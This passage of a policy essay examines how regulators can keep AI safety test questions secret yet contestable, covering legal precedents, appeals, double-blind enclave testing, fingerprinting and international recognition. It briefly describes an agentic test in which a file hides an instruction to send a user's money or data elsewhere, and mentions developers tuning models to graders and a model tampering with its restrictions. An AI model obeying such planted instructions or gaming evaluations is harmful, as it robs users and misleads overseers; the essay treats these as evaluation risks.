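The New York law covered only questions that counted toward the score, so examiners could keep using secret, unscored questions to compare one year's test with the next. A regulator that discloses its scored questions could likewise keep its anchor items secret by leaving them unscored.

In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB*, also in 1979, the US Supreme Court was more protective of secret tests. Ten employees of an electricity company had applied for better jobs at a power plant, but none reached the required score on the company's aptitude tests, so it hired outsiders instead. Their union filed a grievance and asked for the test questions and the employees' answers. The company offered to show them to a psychologist chosen by the union, but the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labor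 law, ordered the company to give them directly to the union.

The Supreme Court ruled that the labor board had gone too far. The board had told the union not to show the questions to employees who might take the tests, but the court doubted that anyone could punish the union for disobeying. The questions might also leak by accident, and the company would then lose tests that had taken considerable time and money to develop.

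The college applicants and the union both wanted to check a result that affected someone's prospects, but New York was willing to lose the questions to disclosure and the Supreme Court was not. The difference makes some practical sense, because a large admission test already needs new questions several times a year, while an employer may use the same aptitude test for many years. A regulator that often replaces its questions can likewise disclose more of them.

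### What a developer may contest under the EU AI Act

When the European Commission tests a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, its request for access must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. The article doesn't require the Commission to show the developer its questions, before or after the test.

Article 78 requires the Commission to protect confidential information, including the developer's trade secrets and source code. It also covers information whose release would harm enforcement of the act, including inspections and audits. The Commission could plausibly rely on this to keep its test questions secret.

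Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives developers the procedural rights that sellers of other products have under EU market surveillance rules. Before the Commission orders a developer to change or withdraw a model, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. The Commission's decision must state its exact grounds and explain how the developer can challenge it. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterward.

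A developer facing a fine has further rights under Article 101. The fine can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Before imposing it, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then review the fine in full and cancel, reduce or increase it.

None of these articles settles whether the "exact grounds" include the test questions. If the Commission says only that a model gave dangerous answers to 40 of 400 questions, the developer can't tell whether the questions were fair or the grading was right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to their own file, subject to legitimate interests in confidentiality. A court might therefore accept a summary of the failures with a few examples, or it might insist that the developer see every question that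 counted against it.

### Ways to challenge an AI test

A regulator can resolve many objections without revealing any questions. It can tell the developer which version of the model it tested, with what settings, and how many questions the model failed in each category. These details may be enough to show that the regulator left out a safety filter, or that the connection broke and the grading program counted 15 empty answers as failures.

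Before anyone takes the test, the regulator can publish everything except the questions and invite comments on it, including the list of hazards, the grading rules, the number of questions and the pass mark. If the grading rules treat ordinary medical advice as dangerous, a developer could then object while there is still time to change them. The Fed's final rules for bank stress tests go further, because the Fed must also publish the models that do the grading.

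Publishing a test's format and grading rules weakens the protection that secrecy provides, because the developer can tune its model to them. If the regulator also releases the exact program that grades the answers, the developer can train against it directly. The regulator can reduce this risk by publishing its instructions for human graders and a few retired examples while keeping the program private. Developers will probably object more often to rules that are too strict than to rules that are too lenient, as Barr expects of banks, so the regulator should also invite comments from independent researchers and consumer groups.

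**A retest on fresh questions.** A developer that blames a failure on bad luck needs another test rather than an explanation. The effect of a retest depends on how the regulator counts the second result. The table extends the earlier example of a 100-question test with a 90% pass mark by adding a second test of the same size for any model that fails.

| Rule after a first failure | Chance that a model with a true rate of 87% passes | Chance that a model with a true rate of 93% fails |
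|---|---|---|
| No retest | 23% | 9% |
| The second score replaces the first | 41% | 0.8% |
| The model must average 90% over both tests | 27% | 2.5% |

Averaging the original and retest scores removes most of the unfair failures and lets few additional weak models through. If the retest score replaces the original, the developer of a weak model gets a second chance to pass by luck. The retest must use exactly the same model, because a changed model is a new submission.

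A retest uses up 100 of the regulator's fresh questions but reveals very little unless the developer can log the questions. It also can't correct a mistake in the grading rules, because the second test will repeat the mistake.

**Review by a cleared expert.** The developer would choose an expert from a list the regulator has approved. The expert would read the disputed questions and answers in a secure room and report which grades were wrong, without describing the questions. The company in the *Detroit Edison* case offered this remedy. The regulator would need the power to fine or ban an expert who revealed the questions, since the lack of a credible penalty was one of the Supreme Court's objections in that case.

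The expert should check answers marked safe as well as those marked unsafe. Say the pass mark is 92% and the grading program has marked 360 of a model's 400 answers as safe, or 90%. The program wrongly marked 10 safe answers as unsafe and 10 unsafe answers as safe, so the mistakes cancel out and the score is correct. If the expert reviews only the 40 answers marked unsafe, 10 of them become safe, the score rises to 92.5%, and the model passes when it should have failed. To avoid this, the expert could also check 90 of the 360 answers marked safe, chosen at random, and multiply the number of mistakes found among them by four to estimate the total.

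Here one more person knows some of the questions, and that person probably also works for AI developers. The regulator could bar experts from advising any developer on safety training for a year or two. The developer must also trust a verdict whose reasons it can't fully see, which may be hard to accept if the penalty is a large fine.

The regulator can show the developer the questions its model failed and then retire them. This option is closest to New York's approach and gives the developer the best chance to find mistakes. If a model fails 40 of 400 questions, the regulator hands over those 40 and must retire them and their close variants. If ten developers appeal in a year and each fails a different 40, the regulator has to replace the equivalent of a whole test, and good questions are expensive to write.

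Models tend to fail the hard questions, so if a regulator keeps retiring those and writing easier replacements, scores will rise even though models have not become safer. Some questions are also dangerous to disclose. A question about a weapon may contain a detail that the developer's staff should not have, and then only a cleared expert should see it.

The regulator could also follow Barr's alternative for banks and keep the secret test without letting it decide anything by itself. He would set capital requirements by published rules and use the stress test to look for weaknesses, though he concedes that the requirements would then fit each bank less closely. For AI, a poor result on the secret test would start an investigation. If the result suggested that a model gives dangerous advice in long conversations, the regulator would write 50 new questions on that weakness and base any order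 or fine on the answers. The developer could then read and contest all the evidence against it, and the regulator would have to disclose only the 50 questions written for the case.

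## How others can check a secret test and accept its result abroad

A cleared expert can check a disputed result for one developer. Researchers, consumer groups and foreign regulators may also doubt the result, but the regulator running the test can't show the questions to all of them. It may even have trouble hiding the questions from the developer, because most commercial models run only on computers the developer controls.

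### Why running a test exposes it

Encryption protects a test question while it travels over the internet to the developer's server, but the server has to decrypt the question before the model can answer it, and the developer can then read and store it. The usual protection is a contract that forbids logging. Trask and colleagues warn that questions could still end up in training data by accident. For example, an engineer who saves an hour of traffic to investigate a fault might leave the file where another team later collects training text.

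Some test holders don't run their most closely guarded questions on commercial models, so that the questions stay secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version, which kept the fully held-out puzzles secret, but nobody learned how well o3 would have done on them.

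A tester could avoid all this by running the model on its own computers, as NIST does with face recognition software. That is easy with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. Developers of other models guard the weights closely. Bucknall and colleagues note that a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, and a thief who copied the weights would get the model for nothing. The thief could also try to remove the model's safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to keep a test secret.

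Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. The problem is mutual when the model's owner and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to keep private. For instance, the evaluator may need the model's weights, while the owner may need details of the test before it will trust the result.

### Testing inside a sealed computer

A double-blind evaluation puts the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

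The chip can also prove which software the enclave is running. It first computes cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, of the software. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The chip then signs the hashes with a key based on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

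Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree to work together, and one of them rents the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party asks the enclave for its signed fingerprints and compares them with those of the software it expects. The request includes a new random number, so that nobody can replay an old reply. If anything differs, the party sends nothing.
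3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can give the other a mock model or a mock test to practice with.
4. The developer sends the weights and the program that runs them, and the tester sends the questions and its own program. Everything travels in encrypted form, and only the enclave can decrypt it.
5. Each party reads and approves the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, provided that an automatic check finds only approved operations in the hidden parts.
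6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test. It releases the result, normally just the aggregate scores, to whichever party or parties they agreed on, and then shuts down.

Blacking out code is possible because even a very secret model consists mostly of ordinary operations, such as multiplying tables of numbers. Hidden code that can use only those operations cannot open an internet connection and send the questions to the developer. It might still copy a question into the model's answer, which is a good reason to keep the answers from the developer.

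Double-blind testing doesn't prevent the developer from learning through its scores, so the regulator still needs to limit submissions.

### What the 2026 pilot showed

Anthropic and the UK's AISI tried an early version of this method in 2024 on GPT-2, an old model, with five rows of a biology dataset. The model and the data were both public, so the trial didn't protect anything confidential, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinates the steps.

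In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a trial in which both the developer and the testers had real secrets to protect (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, on AILuminate prompts about hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons had held these prompts in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined reports that neither tester could see the model's weights and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

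The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no safety scores, so the pilot shows that two organizations can complete a test this way, but not whether the secrecy affected the result. In the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them, so more than aggregate scores left the enclave. This arrangement protected the prompts just as well, but it meant Google could not have checked a grade it disagreed with. A regulator would still need an appeals procedure, such as review by a cleared expert.

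The testers also had to trust Google more than the name "double-blind" suggests. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company operating the machine work together to break it. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its services signed and verified the report on what software was running. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering work, so the testers could not inspect everything or check all of it against the list of approved operations. AVERI knew about this and accepted it.

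Outsiders also could not rebuild an exact copy of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. The chip's lowest layer of software is secret too, but this seems less worrying because every customer gets the same version and a cloud company can't alter it to spy on one tester.

The pilot probably protected the prompts well against careless logging. Someone at Google would have had to subvert the system deliberately to read them. A regulator that worries about deliberate cheating should rent the enclave from a company with no stake in the model, and insist on inspecting all the code that the developer has no strong reason to hide.

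Larger models will be harder to test this way. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of those chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of chips linked by encrypted connections. They estimate that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing does.

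AI agents are also hard to test in an enclave, because blocking outgoing messages cuts them off from the internet. The tester would again need closed copies of websites and tools. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make hacking tests safer, because a model that tampered with its own restrictions would change the fingerprint and stop the test. But their procedure fingerprints each layer of software as it loads, so the enclave would have to repeat the measurement during the test to catch later tampering.

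Like any other audit, a double-blind test can't by itself confirm that the public gets the model that was tested. The enclave can record a fingerprint of the weights it received, but no one could compare it with the public model unless the developer's public servers supplied the same kind of proof.

### Cheaper ways to make a result checkable

A regulator can use fingerprints without any special hardware. Cruz and Aji suggest that organizers put the questions and the scoring program into an encrypted archive and publish its fingerprint before the test. When they later release the archive, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody swapped questions or changed the scoring after seeing the results. If the organizers find a scoring mistake during the test, they should announce it, correct it and rerun every model. The fingerprint doesn't show that the questions were good or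 that nobody leaked them.

A regulator that wants to release only some of the questions can fingerprint each one separately, rather than the whole archive at once, and publish the list of fingerprints. Before fingerprinting a question, it should attach a long random number, because otherwise a developer could fingerprint millions of likely questions and look for matches. If the regulator later shows a developer the 40 questions its model failed, along with their random numbers, the developer can confirm that all 40 were in the original test.

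The regulator can use the same list to release a fair sample of questions. CAISI recommends releasing a representative sample, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator picked the questions that make its test look best. The regulator could remove that doubt by publishing the list of fingerprints, then using the following week's lottery numbers to select 50 of 500 questions. It would then release those 50 with the model's answers and grades.

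A sample of 50 questions is too small to confirm the overall score. A model whose true rate is 92% could easily score anywhere from 84% to 100% on it. The sample is more useful for finding grading errors. If the grading program misgrades 5% of answers, there is a 92% chance that the sample includes at least one of them.

Freezing the model before anyone reveals the questions also helps others repeat a test, because a second tester needs the same model. Cruz and Aji would accept either a copy of the model that the organizers can run or an online service that the developer promises not to change. The organizers can compare a copy's fingerprint with the one the developer registered, but they never see the file behind an online service, so they mostly have to trust the developer.

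The regulator should freeze its own procedure as well. If the connection fails on 10 of 500 questions, a tester who counts those as wrong and a tester who retries them can get scores that differ by up to 2 percentage points for the same model. Cruz and Aji would allow a single retry, and only for technical faults. They would also fix in advance how many times the test runs and how to combine the scores.

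Finally, the regulator can publish questions when it retires them. If it also keeps frozen copies of the models it tested, other researchers could repeat a two-year-old test in full. Newer models will soon have trained on the published questions, so only the archived models can give a fair result. Some questions should stay secret even after retirement. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking datasets, as well as methods for getting around safeguards.

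### Four ways to use a result abroad

These measures would all help a foreign regulator decide whether to trust a secret test. If ten countries each require a 500-question safety test, they could avoid a lot of repeated work through mutual recognition, where one country's authority accepts test results from another.

**Accepting the result unseen.** One country runs the test and the other nine accept its score. This option needs the fewest questions and exposes them to the fewest people. But every mistake in the test affects all ten countries, and the nine have no evidence of their own if the testing country changes its policy. This would have happened in 2026 if they had relied on the American center that stopped publishing its results. They could reduce the risk by asking for the fingerprints, the settings and a random sample.

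**Sharing one pool of questions.** Each country holds the same secret questions and can run the test itself. The danger is that a leak in any one of them spoils the test for all ten. If each holder has an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 18%.

If ten countries each hold a copy of the test and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is about 64%, compared with about 10% for a single holder. To keep the whole group's yearly risk at 2%, each country would have to reduce its own to about 0.2%. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often such institutes leak questions. The holders' risks also may not be independent. If all ten use the same cloud company, one break-in there could expose every copy.

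The countries could instead divide the pool. Each would hold 50 of the 500 questions, test the model on those and share only the score. The chance of a leak somewhere would still be 18%, but a typical leak would expose only a tenth of the questions. On average, 2% of the pool would leak each year instead of 18%. However, the developer would have to arrange access for ten testers.

**Retesting with national questions.** Each country writes its own 500 questions and ignores the others' results. A leak in one country then does no harm elsewhere, but a good model gets ten chances to be unlucky. Say the pass mark is 90% and the model would give safe answers to 92% of all possible questions in every country. By the standard-error formula given earlier, its score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so it has about a 5% chance of failing in any one country. Its chance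 of failing at least once in ten countries is about

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%.

The public might conclude from that failure that the other nine regulators had missed something, when the model had only failed by chance. Repeated testing also gives weak models more chances to pass. A model with a true rate of 88% has about a 9% chance of passing each test, and roughly a 60% chance of passing at least one of the ten. Its developer could then advertise that a government had found it safe.

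If each country averaged in a second test on 500 fresh questions after a failure, as described earlier for appeals, the good model's risk would fall to about 0.5% per country and 5% overall. Using 2,000 questions in each country would reduce the overall risk to less than 1%, but the ten countries would then need 20,000 questions for each round.

**Combining a common public set with national secret sets.** All ten countries run the same public questions, and each adds its own secret ones. Developers can train on the public set, so it shouldn't count toward passing. It shows whether the institutes run and grade tests the same way. If two institutes give the same model the same 1,000 public questions and one reports 94% while the other reports 88%, their settings or grading almost certainly differ, because chance is very unlikely to produce so large a gap. They can fix that before comparing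 their secret results. Those results would also need equating, an adjustment for difficulty, because one country's secret questions may be harder than another's.

| Arrangement | Secret questions needed by ten countries | Effect of one leak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the result unseen | 500 | Spoils the test for all ten | Nine countries have no evidence of their own |
| Share one pool | 500 | Spoils the test for all ten | About an 18% yearly chance of a leak, if each holder's risk is 2% |
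| Retest with national questions | 5,000 | Spoils one country's test | A good model often fails somewhere by chance |
| Common public set and national secret sets | Up to 5,000, plus the public set | Spoils one country's test | Takes the most coordination, and chance failures remain without retests |

The combined arrangement seems the best of the four for countries that can afford to write questions. They could save money by accepting results from each other's secret tests on shared hazards, such as help with weapons, and testing only what is particular to their own country. A country without a testing institute will probably have to accept a foreign result, but it could still pay local experts to write 100 questions in its own language.

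### What the institutes learned by testing together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has tried parts of this. Its members are government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The UK AI Security Institute dates the network's first two joint tests to November 2024 and February 2025.

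The second exercise tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated about 700 English prompts from three public sources into nine other languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Cantonese. They gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model graded the answers, and native speakers checked its grades and made the final decisions.

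Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but all results were within about 10% to 15% of the English ones. If a model gives safe answers 92% of the time in English, a loss at the upper end of that range would leave it at about 80% in another language, below a 90% pass mark. A country that accepted the English result without checking it could approve a model that fails in that country's language. This is a better argument for national questions than distrust of foreign testers, because it applies even when the foreign result is correct.

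Vij and colleagues also found that translation alone doesn't produce a good national test. For instance, an English name in a Japanese prompt can make the prompt less effective. They recommend adapting prompts to each culture, but the adapted prompts differ somewhat between languages, so some of the difference in scores may come from the wording.

The results also depend on who runs and grades the test. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computer setups to see whether that affected the results. In most languages, only a few people checked the grades, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The organizers reported a single run per language, after repeating the test three times in English and twice in Japanese and judging the runs consistent enough. With only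 100 prompts for most types of harm, a gap of a few points between two languages could be due to chance.

A third exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

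The exercise shows how many details countries have to agree on before their scores are comparable. In one type of task, the agent had to read a file for a user, and the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. The agent passed if it ignored or refused that instruction, but failed if it refused the whole task. A country testing only for theft might have counted that refusal as a pass. In some of the original public tests, an AI model simulated the agent's tools, so the same action could get a different response each time. The institutes instead wrote fixed tools by hand so that agents working in different languages would face the same conditions.

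Of the roughly 160 tasks in the fraud and leaks part, Kenya wrote ten for the exercise, and the rest came from public tests. We therefore learn more from both exercises about the common public set in the fourth arrangement than about the national secret sets. The institutes did not have to decide whether to accept a score on questions they couldn't read. In the second exercise, they also didn't have to expose questions to developers, because anyone can run an open-weight model privately.

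In 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice. It covers the settings that affect a model's answers, the criteria for scoring them, and how to draw out a model's abilities. These are the details that most need to match for one country to accept another's score. The guidance is for outside evaluators and doesn't commit any government to accepting a foreign result.

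### The dispute over British access

A country that wants to run its own test also needs access to the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand this access. Most of the developers AISI relies on are American.

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and followed this policy with every new leading model. Business Standard's *Donald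 Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

Kelly reports that the request affected models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had already withheld another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain American organizations. But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still received some leading models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

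On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to questions about it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter.

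The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the announcement alone doesn't confirm that AISI had received the OpenAI and Anthropic models in dispute. The Indian Express quotes his warning that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

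Seventeen days is short, but if Britain had required its own test before release, a developer might have had to choose between delaying its British launch and ignoring a request from the White House. A legal requirement would also have given Britain some leverage, because a developer that withheld its model from testing could not have sold it there. A large market such as the European Union has more of this leverage than a small country whose sales a developer could do without.

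Double-blind testing would not have removed the American objection. It hides the weights, but the tester normally reads the model's answers, which could reveal a new way to break into American systems. As a compromise, AISI could send its encrypted questions to an enclave in the United States and receive only the aggregate scores. AISI would keep its questions secret and get some independent evidence, and the US government could keep potentially dangerous answers in the country. This would work for a fixed test with automatic grading but not for expert red-teaming, because red-teamers need to see the answers.

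A recognition agreement should therefore specify what happens when a country loses access. It could allow other members to test the model on that country's behalf, or let a foreign result count for 60 days until the country's own institute can run its test. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 summit of major economies, in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Standards could help countries accept each other's results, but they would not give any country the right to test an American model. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", so for now access will probably continue to depend on separate agreements with developers and the US government.
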